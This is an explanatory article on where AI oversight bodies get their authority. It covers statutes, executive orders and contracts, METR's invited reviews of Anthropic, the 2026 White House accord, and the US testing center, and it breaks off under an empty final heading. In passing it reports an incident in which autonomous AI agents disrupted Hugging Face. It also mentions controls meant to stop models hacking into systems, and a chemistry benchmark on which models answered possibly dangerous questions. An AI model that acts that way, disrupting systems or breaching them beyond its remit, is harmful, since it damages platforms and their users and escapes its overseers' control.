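# The Authority of AI Oversight Bodies: Statutes, Institutional Homes, Mandates and What They Guarantee

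## How an oversight body gets its authority

An AI evaluation body is a public or private organisation that tests AI models and reports on their abilities, risks or safeguards. Britain founded a government evaluation body in November 2023, and other states followed. Most evaluation bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and test, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters, which excludes the United States and China. Eleven of the twenty have an evaluation body. Of these bodies, only the European AI Office can act on what it finds, through its powers under an EU statute to investigate and fine.

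People use "authority" to mean both a body's entitlement to speak for a state or regulator and its power to make anyone act on its findings. Many bodies have only the first. Suppose such a body tests a model a week before release and finds it dangerous. The body probably has to tell its ministry, but the company may have no duty to do anything, and the minister may want to stop the release and have no law to do it under. What each of them must do depends on documents that predate the finding, namely the act, order or contract that set up the body and any separate laws that bind the company.

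### Legal basis

An oversight body's legal basis is the instrument that creates it or assigns its tasks. The kind of instrument largely determines who can change the body's mandate (its formal tasks) or close it, and how fast.

A statute is the hardest source of authority to undo. In the United States, a law that restructures an agency needs the House, the Senate and the President, or enough votes in both houses to override a veto, according to *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control* (2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. A body has statutory standing when an act of the legislature sets out its existence and functions. (US lawyers also use "standing" for the right to sue, which is unrelated.) Statutory standing gives a body some protection from the executive. In 1973 President Nixon's administration tried to shut the Office of Economic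 Opportunity, which ran grant programmes, by leaving it out of the next budget and telling grantees to wind down. A federal court blocked the closure because the agency's head had no power to end a programme that Congress had ordered to continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) cites the case but describes the case law on the point as limited.

Statutory protection is also limited, because Congress often gives a function to the head of a department rather than to a named office, and the head can then move it between offices. The Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service out of the Transportation Security Administration in 2003 and moved it back in 2005. Many federal offices have no statute of their own. Department heads set them up under a general "housekeeping" law that lets them organise their own staff. The US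 testing center in the Commerce Department is one of these offices, and executive decisions have changed its name and tasks.

An executive order takes effect when the President signs it, and any later President can amend, repeal or replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Obama reversed the policy again in January 2009. A President cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so an oversight body created by executive order depends on funds that a department already has.

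In parliamentary systems the nearest equivalent is a minister's decision, which is about as easy to change. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the mandate of Britain's AI institute changed twice in 15 months.

Licences and contracts bring private bodies into official work. A licence or accreditation lets a private organisation carry out a defined official task, such as certifying systems, for as long as it meets the conditions. The authority that grants it can suspend or decline to renew it. A contract ends on a set date or on notice. METR, a private American evaluator, has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, but the power to demand anything from a developer stays with the Office.

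The history of one British body outside AI illustrates the difference between two of these bases. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigated serious patient safety failures in England, was part of NHS England and worked under ministerial directions. Ministers revoked those directions with another set, the UK government's *NHS England (Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch) (Revocation, Transitional and Saving Provision) Directions* (2023). By then Parliament had created a statutory successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work on 1 October 2023. This was close to codification, which means writing into statute a body that already exists by executive decision. The UK government's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment* argued that only legislation could guarantee the investigators' independence, their powers and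 the confidentiality of what witnesses told them.

The government later decided to abolish HSSIB and move its functions to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care providers, and in May 2026 it put forward a Health Bill to do so. The UK government acknowledged in *Transferring the Health Services Safety Investigations Body to the Care Quality Commission* that this required a change to primary legislation. On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet recorded a new proposal, which keeps HSSIB's current status. In mid-November the bill had only just moved from the Commons to the Lords, according to *Health Bill 2026* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Weightmans. Closing HSSIB would have taken an act of Parliament, whereas a minister could have closed the earlier branch with a new direction. The government dropped the plan before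 the act had passed, though a government with a steady majority could still have abolished HSSIB.

### What the institutional home controls

A body's institutional home is the ministry, agency or organisation that holds its budget, appoints its head and clears its publications. British practice classifies public bodies largely by how separate they are from that home. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, has its own management but legally remains part of its department, according to the UK government's *Public bodies reform*. It gets its money directly from the department, follows the department's policy closely and has no separate legal personality, according to the UK government's *Executive Agencies Guidance*. Anything it signs or publishes is therefore legally the department's. A non-departmental public body usually has separate legal personality. It is funded by a grant and can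 raise a levy. A non-ministerial department has its own line in the government's spending estimates and more control over policy.

Setting up a body further from the ministry takes political effort. Under the UK government's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies*, a department that wants any of these three bodies must first get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury. Under older official guidance, quoted by Health Policy Insight, a new executive body with continuing public funding also normally needs legislation. A testing team inside a ministry avoids most of these requirements, which helps explain why governments could set up AI institutes so quickly, but it then depends on the ministry for its money each year.

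In the United States, control is split between Congress and the President. Congress appropriates the funds, and if it gives money to a named entity for a particular function, the executive generally may not give that money to another entity. The President appoints and supervises the officers who run the agencies. Statutory standing can therefore keep a body open while a new head changes what it works on.

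A statute can also limit the control that a department has over an oversight body it houses. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, the health secretary may direct the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) on how and by when to carry out its functions, and may take over the work if HSSIB fails to comply. But the secretary may not direct the outcome of a particular investigation. A testing team with no statute has no such rule to cite when a minister dislikes a result.

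### Six powers, and a grant for each

The US Supreme Court has held that agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided". The Congressional Research Service cautions that this is too strong as a general rule, since the executive takes some actions under inherent authority or long practice that Congress has accepted. This caveat matters most for mild powers, such as asking questions, which require no special law. A body does need one to force an answer or stop a sale, and having one of these powers does not give it the other.

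An oversight body can start by asking companies to cooperate, and most government AI testers go no further. Schwab and colleagues note that companies choose which models to submit to Britain's AI testing institute. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, points out that a tester that needs companies to keep cooperating is less willing to take strong enforcement action against them.

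The next step is access power, the legal right to demand models, documents or interviews. HSSIB has this power but asks people to share information voluntarily first. If that fails, its investigators can enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak to them, and anyone who obstructs them commits an offence. The offence protects the gathering of evidence but does not make hospitals follow the resulting advice.

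An oversight body also needs separate permission to publish. A tester that received a model by agreement can publish only what the agreement allows, and a team inside a ministry can publish only what the ministry approves. Under its rules, HSSIB publishes its reports but keeps its evidence confidential so that staff will talk to investigators.

A duty to respond requires someone to answer a finding, in public or by a deadline, but not to follow it. Section 116 of the 2022 act, *Response to reports*, is a clear example. Each HSSIB report with recommendations must set a deadline, before which the person it addresses must reply in writing with the actions they propose to take. HSSIB may publish the reply. A recipient who proposes to do very little has still complied, but there is a written record of the proposal under their name.

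HSSIB has no response authority, meaning the legal power to act on a finding by delaying, restricting or withdrawing something. It also has no enforcement power, meaning the power to punish or compel those who break a rule or an order. According to the Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026), HSSIB does not regulate or penalise health service bodies, while the Care Quality Commission does.

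The powers to oversee AI need not all belong to one body. Schwab and colleagues describe jurisdictions where the binding duties come from an office that already had power over the organisations concerned for unrelated reasons. In New South Wales that office is the government as buyer and user of software, whose AI assessment framework binds its own agencies. In the United Arab Emirates it is partly the central bank, which supervises licensed firms. A testing body with no powers may therefore still matter if a buyer or supervisor reads its findings, but only to companies that sell to that buyer or answer to that supervisor. New Zealand's official drafting advice, the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Creating a new public body*, recommends legislating for a new body only where that is necessary to give it the powers, authority and governance it needs.

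### Three senses of legitimacy

Officials often call a testing body "legitimate" without saying in what sense. They may mean that the law authorizes what it does, that experts trust its work, or that the public and the companies accept its conclusions because it reached them fairly.

Political scientists developed a related vocabulary for the European Union. Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input, which comes from citizens' participation in making decisions, and output, which comes from policies that work for them. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput, which depends on whether the process between the two is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. These terms apply only loosely to testing bodies, because Schmidt was judging a whole political system. Still, a statute passed by an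 elected parliament supplies input legitimacy, accurate testing supplies something like output legitimacy, and fair handling of companies and evidence supplies throughput legitimacy.

Schmidt argues that strong output can partly make up for weak input, and the reverse, but that good procedure, or throughput, can make up for neither. Bad procedure (secretive, biased or incompetent) also damages trust in the other two. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, again calls throughput indispensable but no substitute for the others. An evaluation body with superb scientists and a clear statute would probably lose much of its standing with the public if it let companies edit its reports. Careful procedure would not, however, give a body without a statute the right to stop a release.

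### Formal and real authority

Expertise can still influence decisions without legal power. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent proposes projects. Each can put effort into finding out which projects are good, and the principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite project. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, since choosing blindly would be worse, and the agent has real authority.

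The principal checks more when her interests differ more from the agent's. Let *B* be the value to her of her best project, and α the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. She adds effort until its marginal cost equals the marginal gain from checking, (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *e* is the agent's effort. If *e* is 0.9, for illustration, this gain is 0.19*B* when their interests nearly coincide (α = 0.9) and 0.73*B*, almost four times as large, when α = 0.3. With the larger gain, she investigates for herself more often and overrules the agent more often.

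The model describes hierarchies inside organisations, so it applies to AI testing only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. A minister deciding about an AI model usually knows far less than the government's testers and wants roughly what they want, so their advice should carry great weight. A company deciding whether to release its own model knows it well and loses revenue by waiting, so its interests diverge from the testers' when a finding is serious. The same laboratory, with the same report, can therefore have considerable real authority over a minister and little over a developer.

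A body without legal power can also gain influence because companies fear the consequences of ignoring it. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies read ministry guidance as an instruction to "obey", even though it has no legal force. The consequences they expect are administrative and commercial, and the ministry's superior knowledge has little to do with their response.

### Detection and response

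The share of dangerous releases that a testing regime stops is the chance that the tester detects a dangerous model multiplied by the chance that someone responds after a detection. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Regime | Chance of detection | Chance of response given a finding | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled tester, little response | 90% | 10% | 9% |
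| Weaker tester, strong response | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Skilled tester, perfect detection | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Skilled tester, response doubled | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The weaker tester stops four times as many dangerous releases as the skilled one. Perfecting the skilled tester's detection would raise the share of dangerous releases it stops by one percentage point, while raising the share of its findings that are acted on from 10% to 20% would add nine. This calculation leaves out false alarms. A regime that acts on every finding will also delay safe models, and a tester that detects little may raise more false alarms.

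An oversight body that gains authority to respond to problems, but no power to compel access, could detect less than it did before. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent whose interests differ enough from the principal's does better to withhold information from a principal who can overrule him. A developer may likewise share less voluntarily with a tester that can block its product. Healthcare Management's *Health Bill risks 'patient safety bonfire', Lib Dems claim* reports that the Care Quality Commission raised a similar worry about its planned merger with HSSIB, that joining the investigator to the regulator could threaten the "safe space" in which staff speak freely.

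Nobody publishes either percentage for a real evaluation body, but the documents and the record show who created the body and by what instrument, and who can change its mandate or close it, and how quickly. They also show what it can demand and what it can only request, who must respond to its findings, whether anyone has the power to act on them, and what happened when a finding mattered.

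## Private evaluators who work by invitation

A private evaluator has no statute, executive order or ministry behind it. It works at a developer's invitation, under a contract that sets what it may examine and publish. METR, an American non-profit that also helps the European AI Office with its methods, works this way. It has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for the work, though developers give it access and free tokens, the units in which they normally sell use of their models.

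On 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One estimated how much faster Anthropic's research had become and how much of the gain came from AI. The other examined the risk report Anthropic issued in August.

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on research that AI had done on its own. Its roughly 15 interviews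 with key staff covered a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share.

METR's main measure compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. It used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

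Access to unreleased models changed METR's result. Its figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. A government tester who saw only released models might well have missed the acceleration.

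METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains differ from company-wide gains. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may overstate progress on messier work, and its baseline years may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress within 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and was not confident about this.

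Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of Anthropic's staff survey, and noted its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

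METR submitted about 100 pages on the acceleration to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could tell readers only how much access it had, that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drove the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which he said would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

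This is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a weaker one to keep it from a legislature or regulator, which can read documents in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a company analysis within weeks, which would cover new safety and security measures and where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it wrote for itself. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose colleagues had done the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing before its stock-market flotation, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.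 The admission came five days after METR's reports, but Anthropic's own analysis was already under way, so METR's influence on it is hard to judge.

METR could not have compelled any of this. It had no right to the information that Anthropic withheld, and it could not publish its own strongest evidence. Anthropic had no duty to correct the August report, or even to reply, after METR gave its verdict. METR also could not delay a model or slow the research.

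### What the contract settles

An invited evaluator works under a private contract, which sets terms that a statute would make public, such as which topics the evaluator may study, what it may see, who decides on publication and who pays. The terms can differ widely even between the same two parties. On 15 October, midway through METR's acceleration study, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. The details below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from Mowshowitz's quotations, and from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which resulted from a pilot with several companies.

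| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Non-public information from each participating company | Companies could redact or anonymise their own information but could not veto the report |
| METR's acceleration study, August to October 2026 | Broad internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
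| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Similar to the second tier |

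The third tier is a clear improvement on the terms of the acceleration study, because Anthropic can redact only narrow categories and METR can publicly dispute its redactions. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The access is comparable, but bank inspectors work for a regulator with statutory powers, so the bank cannot send them home, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

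Companies can narrow or end such an arrangement. In METR's pilot, a company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers might never learn that it had dropped out. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company can also keep an evaluator on restrictive terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, even if nobody asks it to soften its review.

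Most of the open conflict has been about publication. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control in private talks, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. The information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, can also be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

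Companies reasonably fear leaks, since an evaluator who works inside several laboratories could carry secrets between them. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make evaluators less able to compare companies and more dependent on a single one.

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A commercial evaluator would normally depend on fees as well. Anthropic has chosen one such evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, for embedded work.

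### Arguments for and against evaluation by invitation

Private evaluators can start work without waiting for a legislature. METR's acceleration study took about 11 weeks, and its results were public a week later. Private evaluators can also have the expertise to reject a company's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's survey in May.

Supporters also argue that companies tell an invited evaluator more than they would tell a regulator. Aghion and Tirole's model gives some reason to expect this, since an agent shares less with a principal who can overrule it. Anthropic gave METR forecasts, unreleased scores and a great deal of time with two researchers whom METR thought the best informed in the company on the subject. It might have given a regulator far less without a legal demand. METR's criticism in May does not seem to have reduced its access, since Anthropic gave it employee-level access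 five months later. This is evidence against the suspicion that evaluators must flatter the companies that invite them, although it comes from one company and one evaluator that takes no fees.

The greatest weakness of the arrangement is that developers choose whether to be reviewed. METR's November findings cover only Anthropic. Another developer might be accelerating just as fast, and outsiders would not know unless it also invited someone in. A company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, or to choose a less demanding evaluator. Redaction is another weakness, because readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz regretted the extent of the cuts but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all.

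The same weaknesses can affect the investigation of accidents. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* describes a report on an incident in which autonomous AI agents disrupted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, although the researchers said the main conclusions remained. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against company retaliation.

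### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document at the White House. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The document's title is *The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities*, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that Trump told federal agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence.

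The signers of the AI accord committed their companies to "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for these layers, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Date agreed in December |
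|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
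| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord has no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". The signatories wrote that companies "should" adopt the four layers and that "it may make sense to codify" them later. They added that each of their companies was committed to the controls whether or not the law required them.

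The accord goes further than the promises that seven companies made at the White House in 2023. Those companies agreed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The 2026 text at least directs the auditor's findings to a committee of the board of directors. The board can normally overrule the company's managers, so a warning would reach people with the power to delay a release. But directors answer to shareholders, and delay costs money. The company chooses the auditor, who has no duty under the accord to publish or to tell the government. The text sets no standard of independence and does not specify how much access the auditor should have. A company could hire an auditor on the terms of Anthropic's first tier and still meet the December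 deadline.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company makes it to the public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Proof that the company intended to deceive is not required. A company that falsely tells its customers it has hired an auditor may therefore break the law, even though the law does not require it to hire one.

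If a signatory announced that an independent auditor had confirmed that its controls work, when the auditor had reported serious failures, it would be making a false statement about an existing fact, and the FTC could bring a case. The FTC would have a good argument that the statement was material, because the signatories themselves wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

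The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5. Instead, it typically obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2012, for example, Facebook accepted an order to settle FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. State attorneys general can act separately under their own consumer-protection laws, many of which allow fines for a first violation. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so some states may take more interest in such cases.

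Deception law has limits as a way to enforce safety promises. The most basic is that it compares a company's conduct with its words, so a company that releases a dangerous model has not deceived anyone if it never promised to hold such models back. Vague promises are also hard to enforce. If a company says only that it will "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January, it would be difficult to show that missing the date deceived consumers.

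A company can also revise a promise before it breaks it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without having published the full definition. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. A deception case would have to show that the old promise, or the way the company presented the change, was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

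In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Such advice may lead companies to make fewer or vaguer commitments, since precise ones are the easiest to enforce.

Enforcement also depends on officials who want to bring cases. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced after the accord, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He is therefore part of the administration's partnership with the companies his agency would have to investigate. The FTC could still bring a case, but for now the states seem more likely to.

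### The proposal for a clearinghouse

The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. Their plan would change who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. They begin by complaining that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors the companies select. This is slightly overstated, because government bodies also test models, though mostly those that companies agree to submit.

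Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI auditors and accredit them against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support a pool of accredited auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor could publish a harsh report without losing its next job, because the developer would not choose its auditor. The model resembles financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies. The proposal is stricter, however, because public companies still choose their own auditors.

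The clearinghouse would handle the selection and payment of evaluators, and new evaluators could enter the field without first winning a developer's favour. The fee is voluntary, though, so a developer that dislikes the terms could stay out, just as it can now decline to invite METR. Neutral assignment would not by itself end disputes over redaction or oblige anyone to act on a finding. Some bills in Congress would go further by licensing verifiers whose findings would require an official response.

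Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors under federal oversight partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, which concerned the President's removal of an FTC commissioner. But political pressure could also affect which evaluators the clearinghouse accredits. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to review frontier models because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. If the clearinghouse answered to such officials, they might refuse to accredit the most experienced evaluators.

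## The US testing center: created and reshaped by executive decision

The US testing center, in the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models for the federal government. Congress funds it each year but has never passed a law that establishes it or sets its tasks. It has had three names under two Presidents since 2023, and the executive branch made every change.

The US testing center began as the AI Safety Institute. In late October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave tasks to many agencies. Within days the Commerce Department announced the institute, which it placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) credits Biden's order with establishing the institute, while Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Admin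 Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department created it at Biden's direction. Mitchell's account fits later events better, because the institute stayed open after Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with the past and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". A month later, Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center more work, including evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

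The center received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the executive order of 29 September 2026 made "super intelligence" the official term. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page presents the term as a better description of fast-advancing technology. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the afternoon of 30 September. The center stayed at NIST, where FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* still placed it in late October. NIST's director is the center's acting head.

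NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the present mandate. The center is industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American with foreign systems and looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. The center is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task fits badly with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could strengthen the case for the foreign rules the center is supposed to oppose.

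### Why the center survived the revocation

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he cancelled its instructions to agencies but did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department had set up under its own powers. The revocation also did not affect a 2020 law that separately directs NIST to support AI standards and measurement.

Congress had also appropriated money for the institute, but this gave it limited protection. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Congress provided "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026. In appropriations law, such wording normally sets a ceiling, so the department may spend less.

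The law therefore allowed the institute to survive, but Lutnick could still have closed it. He probably kept it because the new administration had a use for it. Its staff could test Chinese models, and the leading American developers already worked with it. The institute kept working between the revocation and the renaming, and in February 2025 it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wants to put the center into statute, said in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk. He thought it unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency.

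### What the testing agreements promise

The center has no power to demand access to models, so it tests unreleased ones only when their developers agree. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, and late that year the institute and its British counterpart tested a model from each company before release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios, they allow the government to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. The department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson called them "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). Such documents usually record what the parties intend and create few duties that a court would enforce.

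The terms Axios describes concern access, and do not require a company to submit every model, wait for the results before release or fix what the testers find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. A company can presumably also leave a voluntary agreement, as companies could leave METR's pilot.

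An agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, may have more practical effect. NIST lists a memorandum with the agency to support evaluation when the government procures models for USAi, its platform for trying out AI tools. A federal buyer needs no new law to refuse a model that tests badly, though it can do so only for its own use.

The center also works with outside evaluators. Its agreement with Scale AI produced a first benchmark, DualChem, in late October 2026. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time, with the best scoring roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their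 models on them.

### From April to August 2026

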